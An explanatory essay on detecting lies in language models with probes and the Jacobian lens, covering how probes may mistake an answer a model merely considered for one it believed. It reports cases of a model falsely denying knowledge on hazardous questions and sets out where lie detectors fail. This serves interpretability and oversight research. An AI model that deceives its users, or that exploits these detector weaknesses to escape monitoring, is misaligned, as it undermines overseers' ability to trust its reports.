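# Considered Answers and Committed Beliefs in Probe-Based Lie Detection

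## How a probe is used to detect a lie, and the step that may fail

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a language model's internal activity while the model processes text. Researchers have trained probes to detect properties such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment, and some have recently trained them to judge whether a model is lying. With a working lie detector of this kind, a developer could ask a model about its goals or knowledge and check the answer against the model's internal activity.

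The transcript alone is sometimes not enough to detect a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines replies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to questions on hazardous subjects. In 190 cases the whole reply was "I do not know the answer." The model knew the answer in 78 of these cases, according to the benchmark's checks, and in the other 112 the denial was honest. Because the replies are identical, a reader could not tell the false denials from the honest ones. A probe might be able to, and it adds almost no computation to running the model.

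A language model may represent several possible answers before it gives one. An answer that a probe recovers could therefore be one the model believed and withheld, or one it only considered.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which splits into five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. From the last layer's vector at "the", the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including "Angels". The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

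The list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position is an activation. The running vector at each position, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, likens it to a shared memory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

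h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position and often retrieves facts. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there until a later layer cancels it.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. She collects statements that she can label as true or false, runs each through the model, and stores the activation at a chosen layer and position. A common choice is the end of the statement, since information only flows forward: in "The earth is round", the activation at "The" contains nothing about "round". Other detectors average over all the tokens of a response. A linear probe then computes

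score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. For example, 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

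Training adjusts w and b but not the language model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the standard logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−ys)) for an example with label y (+1 or −1) and total s. A total of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 when the label is +1 and 2.13 when it is −1, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recommends a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones and uses the difference as w.

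Two measures describe how well a probe performs. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The second is the share of lies the probe flags at a given threshold, which a deployed detector needs to decide when to raise an alarm. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets its threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Al Zami and colleagues report a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold of this kind.

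### Three families of probe

The probes in the lie-detection literature work this way and differ mainly in their training data. A knowledge probe scores possible answers to a question for correctness. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trains one on correct and incorrect answers that the model generated. The probe takes the activation for a question together with a candidate answer and outputs the probability that the answer is right.

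Truth probes learn from statements that someone else has written, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and output a score for true versus false. The model is given these statements and need not assert anything. Deception probes learn to separate deceptive from honest responses or instructions. One widely used recipe pairs factual statements with a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that calls for either honesty or deception. These probes output a score for deceptiveness, whatever the topic.

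A knowledge or truth probe yields a claim about the world, which an investigator must compare with the model's reply. A deception probe is supposed to indicate directly whether the model is lying.

### The inference from a reading to a lie

Let p be a claim, for instance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The argument that takes an investigator from a probe's score to an accusation runs as follows:

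1. The probe decodes p, as the correct answer, from the model's activations.
2. So the model represents p.
3. So the model holds p true.
4. The model asserts not-p.
5. So the model lies.

The model's assertion, meaning the answer it states, is on record, but everything else needs support. For technical reasons, a probe may decode truth even when the model doesn't represent it. The probe may have picked up a feature that merely accompanied truth in its training data, or a large, flexible probe may have learned to compute the property itself. Researchers have reasonable checks for the second problem, including one described by Barez and colleagues in which the labels are assigned at random and the probe is trained again. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success comes from its own capacity and tells us little about the model.

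The final line depends on what counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues adopt a common definition, a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and note that everyday usage also requires an intent to deceive. "Lie" has the stricter, everyday sense here. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might have come to sincerely believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex with no internal sense that it is false. Neither case is a lie under either definition, even though the model would say the same words if it were lying.

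The central question, however, is whether a model that represents p also believes p. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents a claim as true, persists across contexts and guides what the model does. A model can represent a claim without believing it, for example as something the user said, a popular misconception, the view of a character in a story, or one possible answer among several.

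Some researchers avoid the question by defining belief through behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, take a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. This definition gives usable labels and rules out simple ignorance. But the evidence comes from other occasions, so it doesn't establish what state the model was in when it gave the false answer. There is also no easy independent check because, as Cooney and colleagues observe, showing that a model believes something contrary to what it says is already a form of lie detection.

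### Information that the model does not use

One reason to doubt the step is that a probe can find information that plays no part in producing the model's answer. The residual stream keeps much information from earlier processing, and Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may decode it even where no later layer reads it. The probe is trained to predict the researcher's labels, so it will use anything in the activation that helps.

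Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice. These forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and he keeps buying stocks based on what he believes. Similarly, a probe's output can be accurate and depend on information from the model without being what the model believes or acts on.

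*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case of this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping the activations there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swaps changed the prediction at positions where probes recovered little about the count. These are vision models on a narrow task, so the result doesn't show how often language models carry answers they don't use.

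Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. The usual advice now is to treat a probe's reading as a hypothesis and test it by intervention, which means changing the activation during a run and seeing whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies such a test to the activation components that a probe relies on. Removing the components that also mattered to the output changed the model's answers far more than removing those that mattered only to the probe.

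### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". At some middle layer, the activations represent Canberra with weight 0.5, Sydney with 0.4 and Melbourne with 0.1. These weights measure how strongly the activations represent each city at that layer, not the probabilities of the final output. A knowledge probe reading this layer would presumably rank Canberra first, and the five-line argument would then imply that the model lied. At least four explanations fit the same facts.

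The model may indeed have lied. It held that Canberra is the capital, and it said "Sydney" in order to mislead the user.

Alternatively, both cities were active candidates, meaning answers represented in the activations that the model may or may not go on to select. (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that models do represent unspoken words of roughly this kind.) Canberra was slightly ahead at the layer the probe read. Later layers added more support for Sydney, perhaps because text about Australia mentions it so often, and Sydney became the selected answer, the candidate that dominates the others. On this account the model made an ordinary mistake, since it never concluded that the answer was Canberra.

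A third possibility is that the answer belongs to a persona, a character or viewpoint that the model has been asked or trained to speak from. If the system prompt describes a badly informed tourist, "Sydney" may be what the tourist would say. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model's default assistant character consistently says, even if it fits the role, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. Cooney and colleagues allow that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case there is no lie. The first policy is sensible for protecting users, but it defines a lie by comparing what the model says in two contexts, so a detector can satisfy it without having found any intent to mislead.

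Finally, the error may occur when the internal state is converted into output. Many systems draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. If the final probabilities matched the invented weights, such a system would say "Sydney" four times in ten even though Canberra still had the highest weight. In longer answers, as Gekhman and colleagues note, choosing the most probable token at each step can also produce a wrong answer, even when the model assigns a higher overall probability to a correct one.

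### Commitment to truth and commitment to saying

These explanations involve different kinds of commitment. A model is committed to a claim's truth when it treats the claim as true in its further processing and behaviour. It is committed to saying something when it has selected those words as its answer. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide in a sincere answer, but a lie requires them to differ.

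| Explanation | Is the model committed to Canberra's being the capital? | Is it committed to saying "Sydney"? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes |
| Lost competition | No | Yes |
| Persona's answer | Possibly, outside the role | Yes, as the character's answer |
| Fault in conversion | Possibly | No |

A linear probe's score measures how much of the activation lies along one direction at one layer. It does not measure how that component arose or what later layers do with it, so the probe does not directly measure what is in either column. Suppose a suppressed belief in Canberra makes w·h + b equal to 2. A strong losing candidate could also make it equal to 2, and the probe would output 0.88 in both cases.

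Training only on honest examples cannot remove the ambiguity, because in those examples the model says the true answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem with a small game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the secret bit and the required reply always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required reply will look like a truth probe with its outputs reversed. For a model that deceived rivals on every test trial, the probe trained only on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, while one trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

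The remedy worked because the experimenter knew the bit and could supply examples in which the truth differed from the required reply. Even then, as Jayabahu stresses, the result shows what a probe can decode but doesn't establish what the model believed or used. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, an investigator knows the correct city and the city the model named. She has no separate record of which city the model believed was the capital, so she has no label for training a probe to detect that belief.

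## Answers that are active inside a model but never given

The Canberra example relies on the assumption that a model's activations can represent several cities before the model names one. Testing this requires a measurable definition of "active" and a way to identify words in the residual stream that the model does not output.

An answer is an active candidate at a given layer and token position if it is a possible answer to the question the model is processing and the activation there represents it strongly. In practice, an answer counts as strongly represented if it ranks among the top k words in a readout of that activation, for some k that the researcher chooses. Whether an answer is active therefore depends on k. An answer that ranks twentieth is active at k = 25 but not at k = 1, and the experiments below mostly use values in this range.

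### The Jacobian lens

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. Most of the evidence on unspoken answers comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, immediately or later in the text.

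Building the lens starts with a small change to the activation h(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at the same position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records these effects. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in component i of the final vector per unit of change in component j of the earlier one. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts, starting positions t and later positions t′ gives one matrix per layer:

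J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and send the result through the model's ordinary output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Sorting the probabilities produces the ranked list.

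The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with how that prompt happens to use it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, relates the averaged matrix to the best possible linear readout of the outputs a model anticipates, and works out how much nonlinear effects make the two differ.

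The J-lens is closely related to the linear probes of the previous section. Softmax and rescaling don't change the order of the words, so a word's rank depends only on the inner product of the activation with one direction for that word, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains. This is the same operation as w·h in a probe, except that a J-lens direction comes from the model's own computation and needs no labels. The J-lens score is also easier to interpret, but it measures a disposition to say a word. An activation that leads to "The capital is Canberra" and one that leads to "The capital is not Canberra" could therefore both give "Canberra" a high score.

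Two older methods work similarly. The logit lens skips J_ℓ and applies the output step directly to the intermediate activation. This works well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones, which encode information differently. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output, so it is poor at finding answers that the model doesn't give. For example, one prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage.

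The same directions allow an intervention, the coordinate swap, which exchanges one word for another inside the model. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap computes

c = V⁺h, then h_patched = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which is necessary because the two directions needn't be at right angles. The pair c contains the activation's coordinates along them. If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the patched activation has 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant", and everything outside the plane of the two directions stays as it was. The rest of the run then proceeds normally.

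### Rival answers in the readout

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". They also compared ten possible answers in each of 14 categories and found that the order of the answers in the readout correlated with their order in the model's output probabilities, more strongly in later layers. The activation therefore carried a ranking of the alternatives as well as the top answer. Some correlation is built in because the lens is derived from effects on output, but the swap shows that the model's answer depended on the activation that the lens measured.

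More words can be active at once when they are related. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers applied the lens at each comma, counting a list word as active if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were active within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were active at any one comma, and only one or two at a single layer.

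Gurnee and colleagues think that the model was representing the category of animals, using the directions of the words that belong to it, rather than considering 80 separate animals. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, likewise describe many active tokens but only a few coherent ideas. The animals also disappeared together when a list moved on to colours, and a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate the readout. This makes a probe harder to interpret, because an answer may be active only as a member of its category. If a question about Australia activates the country's cities as a group, Canberra will be among them whether or not the model has singled it out.

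Counting gives a clearer case of rival answers. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the readout in the middle layers contained "forty", 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". At most one of these could be the line's length. The leading number was often wrong. For Claude Opus 4.5, it matched the true length 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction.

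Words may also become active merely because a prompt mentions them. In another experiment, the model copied out a sentence about a painting while the prompt told it what to think about. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was at the top of the readout while the model was partway through writing "crookedly". When the prompt instead described the concept as irrelevant to the task, the concept was active much less often, but still more often than when the prompt didn't mention it, in which case it was almost never active. Mentioning the concept without any instruction activated it on most trials, and telling the model not to think about it did so about as often. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to people's difficulty in not thinking about a white bear. The same effect could easily arise in lie detection.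 If a user asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, the question alone may make "Sydney" active.

Sometimes a model appears to need an answer to be active in order to avoid giving it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was asked for a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France". Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect. At later layers, removing "France" made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. A monitor that took early "France" activity as a sign that the model was about to say "France" would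 therefore be wrong in the second task, where that activity helped the model avoid the word.

### Answers retrieved before they are needed

The examples so far involve a question the model is already trying to answer, but models also look up facts before they are needed to answer a question. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), drawing on earlier research into factual recall. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model combines the two names at the token "Jordan" and looks up facts about the person, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before the text mentions a sport. Later positions retrieve whichever of these facts are relevant.

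Under the definition above, "basketball" is active at "Jordan" but isn't yet a candidate, because there is no question for it to answer. It becomes a candidate when the model processes "plays the sport of". "Chicago" never becomes one, although a probe for the city could presumably find it. Models probably retrieve facts this way routinely, because they process a name before the later text that determines which facts are needed. A true statement can therefore be present in the activations for reasons unrelated to the answer the model is about to give.

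Rhyming verse provided an early example of answers prepared in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line, although the Anthropic researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. The model ended the line with "rabbit", so "habit" was active but never appeared. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, have since devised simpler tests of such planning, which steer the activations directly, and applied them to rhymes and question answering in many models.

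A planned word can also influence the words before it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, after the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens readout contained "fight", and the model's next line ended in "coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the preceding word changed too, and the line ended in "morning light".

### Candidates and intermediate steps

Many active words are not possible answers. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens readout contains "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompt calls for a number, so "spider" is an intermediate step rather than a candidate answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

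Comparing this with the sports example suggests a way to tell candidate answers from intermediate steps. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby", as expected if the swap exchanges one candidate for another, whereas replacing "spider" with "ant" made it say something that follows from "ant". This difference helps when candidates and steps look alike. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49, and 21, then 42, and finally 49 became prominent in the J-lens readout. Someone who saw only the 42 might mistake it for an answer the model had considered and rejected, when it was a step toward the correct one.

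The swap doesn't always work. On 50 questions that required an unspoken step of this kind, swapping that step for a random one produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a related experiment, failures were more common when the original word had been only weakly active. A more serious worry is that the direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", in which case the swap would insert some of the new answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the intermediate word and the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the step before it computed the answer.

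Independent work supports the readings more clearly than it supports this separation. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces the spider readout on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The readout's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, attempted a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. They had moderate success with instructions to think about a concept, and they replicated the experiments on text in other languages.

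However, in the questions that required an unspoken step, swapping the final answer was more effective throughout than swapping the step, as one would expect if the supposed step were partly a stand-in for the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, which he thinks could be due to experimenter error or the weaker model. Even so, he considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for a store of unspoken intermediate concepts persuasive. But the evidence that separates steps from answers still comes mainly from Claude models.

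### Activity without use, and use without activity

Words in a J-lens readout can go unused, like the object counts in the image models of the previous section. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages without naming their language and set it several tasks. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was active whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and its choice of author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its continuation didn't depend on which word was active. It could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

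Line length gives the opposite result. A model continuing a passage with regular line widths breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must represent length in some form. But number words were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readout during this task, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

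An answer's activity and its use can therefore each occur without the other. Even if "Canberra" is missing from the readout when a model says "Sydney", the model may still have the information in a form the lens doesn't read.

An ordinary probe can sometimes detect information that the J-lens does not show. J-lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, whereas a probe can use all of it. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for simple properties of a text, such as verb tense or programming language, and removed the part of each probe that overlapped with the J-lens directions. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

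In the same experiment, the researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The instruction raised "python" sharply in the J-lens readout but hardly moved the probe for Python code, which did respond to real Python. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. At least for these properties, the model represented what it was imagining differently from what was actually in the text. This is encouraging for probe-based lie detection, although all four are properties of the text the model was given. A model asked about Australia has no such text to inspect, and the experiment doesn't show whether an answer it merely considers would differ in the same way from one it accepts.

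### Single words without relations

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name a concept directly only if the concept is a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. When the unspoken concept was "photosynthesis", the closest result from the J-lens was "phot". Many factual answers are names that also take several tokens, and a lens could easily miss one of them while listing a shorter competing answer.

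Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the template lens. They build it by averaging activations over passages that end just before a chosen word. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven inside the model, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. But the template lens requires a vocabulary chosen in advance, and it sometimes skips ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

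Some readouts are also uninterpretable. In roughly the first third of the layers, they are mostly noise, and it is unclear whether those layers contain no unspoken words or the lens fails to read them. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives, whether from errors in the method or from people misreading the lists. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, for instance when a word such as "fake" appears during an audit, but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. He would also like data on how often it is wrong. Such data would be especially important for lie detection, because a false positive there would be a false accusation of lying.

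Even an accurate readout doesn't show how its concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which concept is bound to which. If a readout contains "Canberra", "Sydney", "capital" and "wrong", the model may have judged that Sydney is the wrong answer, or that Canberra is, or it may be representing that people often get this question wrong. The readout and the score for "Canberra" would be the same in all three cases.

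## How one answer is selected across a model's layers

Several candidate answers can be active in a model at once, but the model gives only one. Selection is the process by which one candidate comes to dominate the others within a single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce one token). Dominance requires more than ranking first, because some word always ranks first. In the Canberra example, a middle layer represented Canberra with weight 0.5 and Sydney with 0.4, so neither dominated. If a later layer had Sydney at 0.9 and Canberra at 0.05, Sydney would be the selected answer at that layer. The researcher must decide how large a lead counts as dominance, just as she chooses k when defining an active candidate.

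If a model selects an answer gradually, the choice remains unsettled at many layers, and a probe's output depends on how far selection has progressed at the layer it reads. If the model switches to one answer abruptly, a probe placed after the switch will mostly read the selected answer.

### Interpreting an ambiguous word

The clearest evidence of an abrupt switch comes from an experiment with ambiguous input in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model starts processing a token by looking up its embedding, the vector that stands for the token before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

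e = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

The model reads country B at α = 0 and country A at α = 1. At values in between, it receives a vector that corresponds to no word. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the activation at the mixed token at every sampled layer.

They then measured which country the activation resembled. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the same sentence with the unmixed countries, the position of h on the line between them is

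share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It doesn't depend on the J-lens, so the lens cannot have produced the result.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. "Sharp" describes this response to α, not the speed of change from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9. This amount fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so the sharpening took around a fifth of the layers.

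An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation was halfway between the two countries, or that half resembled A and half resembled B. To tell which, the researchers looked at individual cases, using the value of α at which each pair was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the part of the activation along the J-lens directions mostly resembled one country or the other, while the rest of the activation still had many shares near 0.5. In deeper layers, the rest also came to resemble one country or the other. Two probes applied to the same layer halfway through the model could therefore give different results about whether it had selected a country, depending on which part of the activation they used.

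This experiment concerns how a model interprets its input, and choosing an answer may work differently. Text has one word at each position, so it makes sense for a model to settle on a single reading of it. In a question about Australia's capital, by contrast, every word is clear, and any uncertainty comes from what the model recalls. The rival answers may also reach the final position at different layers. The model doesn't need to eliminate all but one of them, because it can assign probability to several answers in its output.

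### Choosing what to name

The sport-naming experiment of the previous section bears more directly on how a model chooses an answer. The order of the candidates in the J-lens readout matches their order in the output more closely at later layers. This could be because the model keeps adjusting its ranking until it answers, but the match would probably improve with depth even if the model had chosen early, because later layers have less computation left before the output.

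The swaps give better evidence that the readout reflects the choice. Gurnee and colleagues picked replacements from outside the model's ten most probable answers, such as "Rugby" for "Soccer". Swapping the J-lens directions brought the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials. They then built a vector for each concept from the activations before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]", and split it into a part along J-lens directions and a remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the vector's variance. A probe trained on whole activations could therefore identify the sport mainly from components that have almost no influence on which sport the model names.

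A smaller experiment, with seven prompts, examined when the model selects an item. In each prompt, the user asked the model to think of an item from some category but not to reveal it yet. The item the model later named was already at or near the top of the readout while the model was still processing the user's message. This was usually not true of the base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. The assistant model may have selected the item before it began to reply. Alternatively, the item may have been the most familiar one in its category, which would make it both active early and likely to be named later, without any selection in between.

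The repeat-or-switch experiment distinguishes the strategy a model chooses from one the prompt only mentions. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with a single character. At the prompt's final full stop, the middle layers contained "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Mentioning a word often makes it active, and both versions named both strategies, but only the strategy that fitted the outcome was strongly active. When the researchers swapped the two strategies inside the model, its reply changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

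Nanda finds this result particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the model to represent a strategy at that full stop unless it later uses it to work out the letter. The result is good evidence that a selected option can determine the output, but weaker evidence that options compete. Being happy or sad determines which strategy is appropriate, so the model could have computed "switch" directly without first giving "repeat" serious weight.

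### When a factual answer becomes available

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) followed answers through the layers for short factual questions like the Canberra example. The study tested four open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,256 facts whose answers came from a set of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. Rana recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt, where the model produces its answer.

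For each answer at each layer, Rana averaged the activations of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer, whether or not it was correct. This average is the answer's centroid. Rana then took questions about other subjects and checked which centroid of the right type (country, city, language or sport) was nearest. Readability is the share of questions for which the nearest centroid belongs to the answer the model goes on to give. It jumped within a single layer in every model:

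| Model | Depth of the jump | Readability one layer before | Readability at the jump | Highest readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |

Randomly reassigning the answers gave only 6% to 8%, so the activations contained some information about the answer before the jump.

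Readability overstates how sudden the change is, because it counts an answer as readable even when its lead is narrow. Rana also measured the ratio of the distance between centroids to the scatter of questions around their own centroid, and this ratio kept rising for about ten layers after the jump. The eventual answer thus seems to take the lead abruptly and then widen it more gradually. The jump was much smaller for sports, at 7 to 19 percentage points compared with 41 to 52 for the other types. There were at most ten sports, all from one type of question, so it's unclear whether sports are really different.

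To test whether the models use these positions, Rana took wrongly answered questions and moved the activation at one layer:

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

For example, if a model answered "Chile" when the right answer was "Argentina", the move would subtract the Chile centroid and add the Argentina centroid. In layers before the jump, these moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. At 90% of the model's depth, they corrected 83% to 97%, while random moves of the same length corrected 2% to 4%.

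Early moves are small because early centroids are close together, so Rana also tried enlarging them in Llama-3.2-1B. A move equal to 17% of the activation's typical length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the jump and at most 2% before it. Even a 44% move corrected no more than 4% before the jump, the same as a random move. Late moves are harder to interpret because they are large and close to the output, so they might write the new answer in directly. Rana therefore puts more weight on the change at the jump and on the failure of random moves.

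One possible explanation for why early moves fail is that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. Rana has not tested this, but models do retrieve facts about a person at the person's name, as in the Michael Jordan example. If the explanation is right, answers might compete partly at earlier positions, and the result would reach the last position at the jump. A probe at the last position could then miss the competition entirely.

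Models that answer wrongly sometimes come close to selecting the right answer. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option when the same question is posed as multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models but only 6% in the smallest. At the jump, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 in other wrong answers. Where the median was 1, the right answer's centroid was the nearest in at least half of the model's near misses, yet the model gave a different answer. A model that answers "Sydney" could similarly have Canberra ranked first or second at this layer. A knowledge probe there might well report Canberra, even though the model had merely failed to select it.

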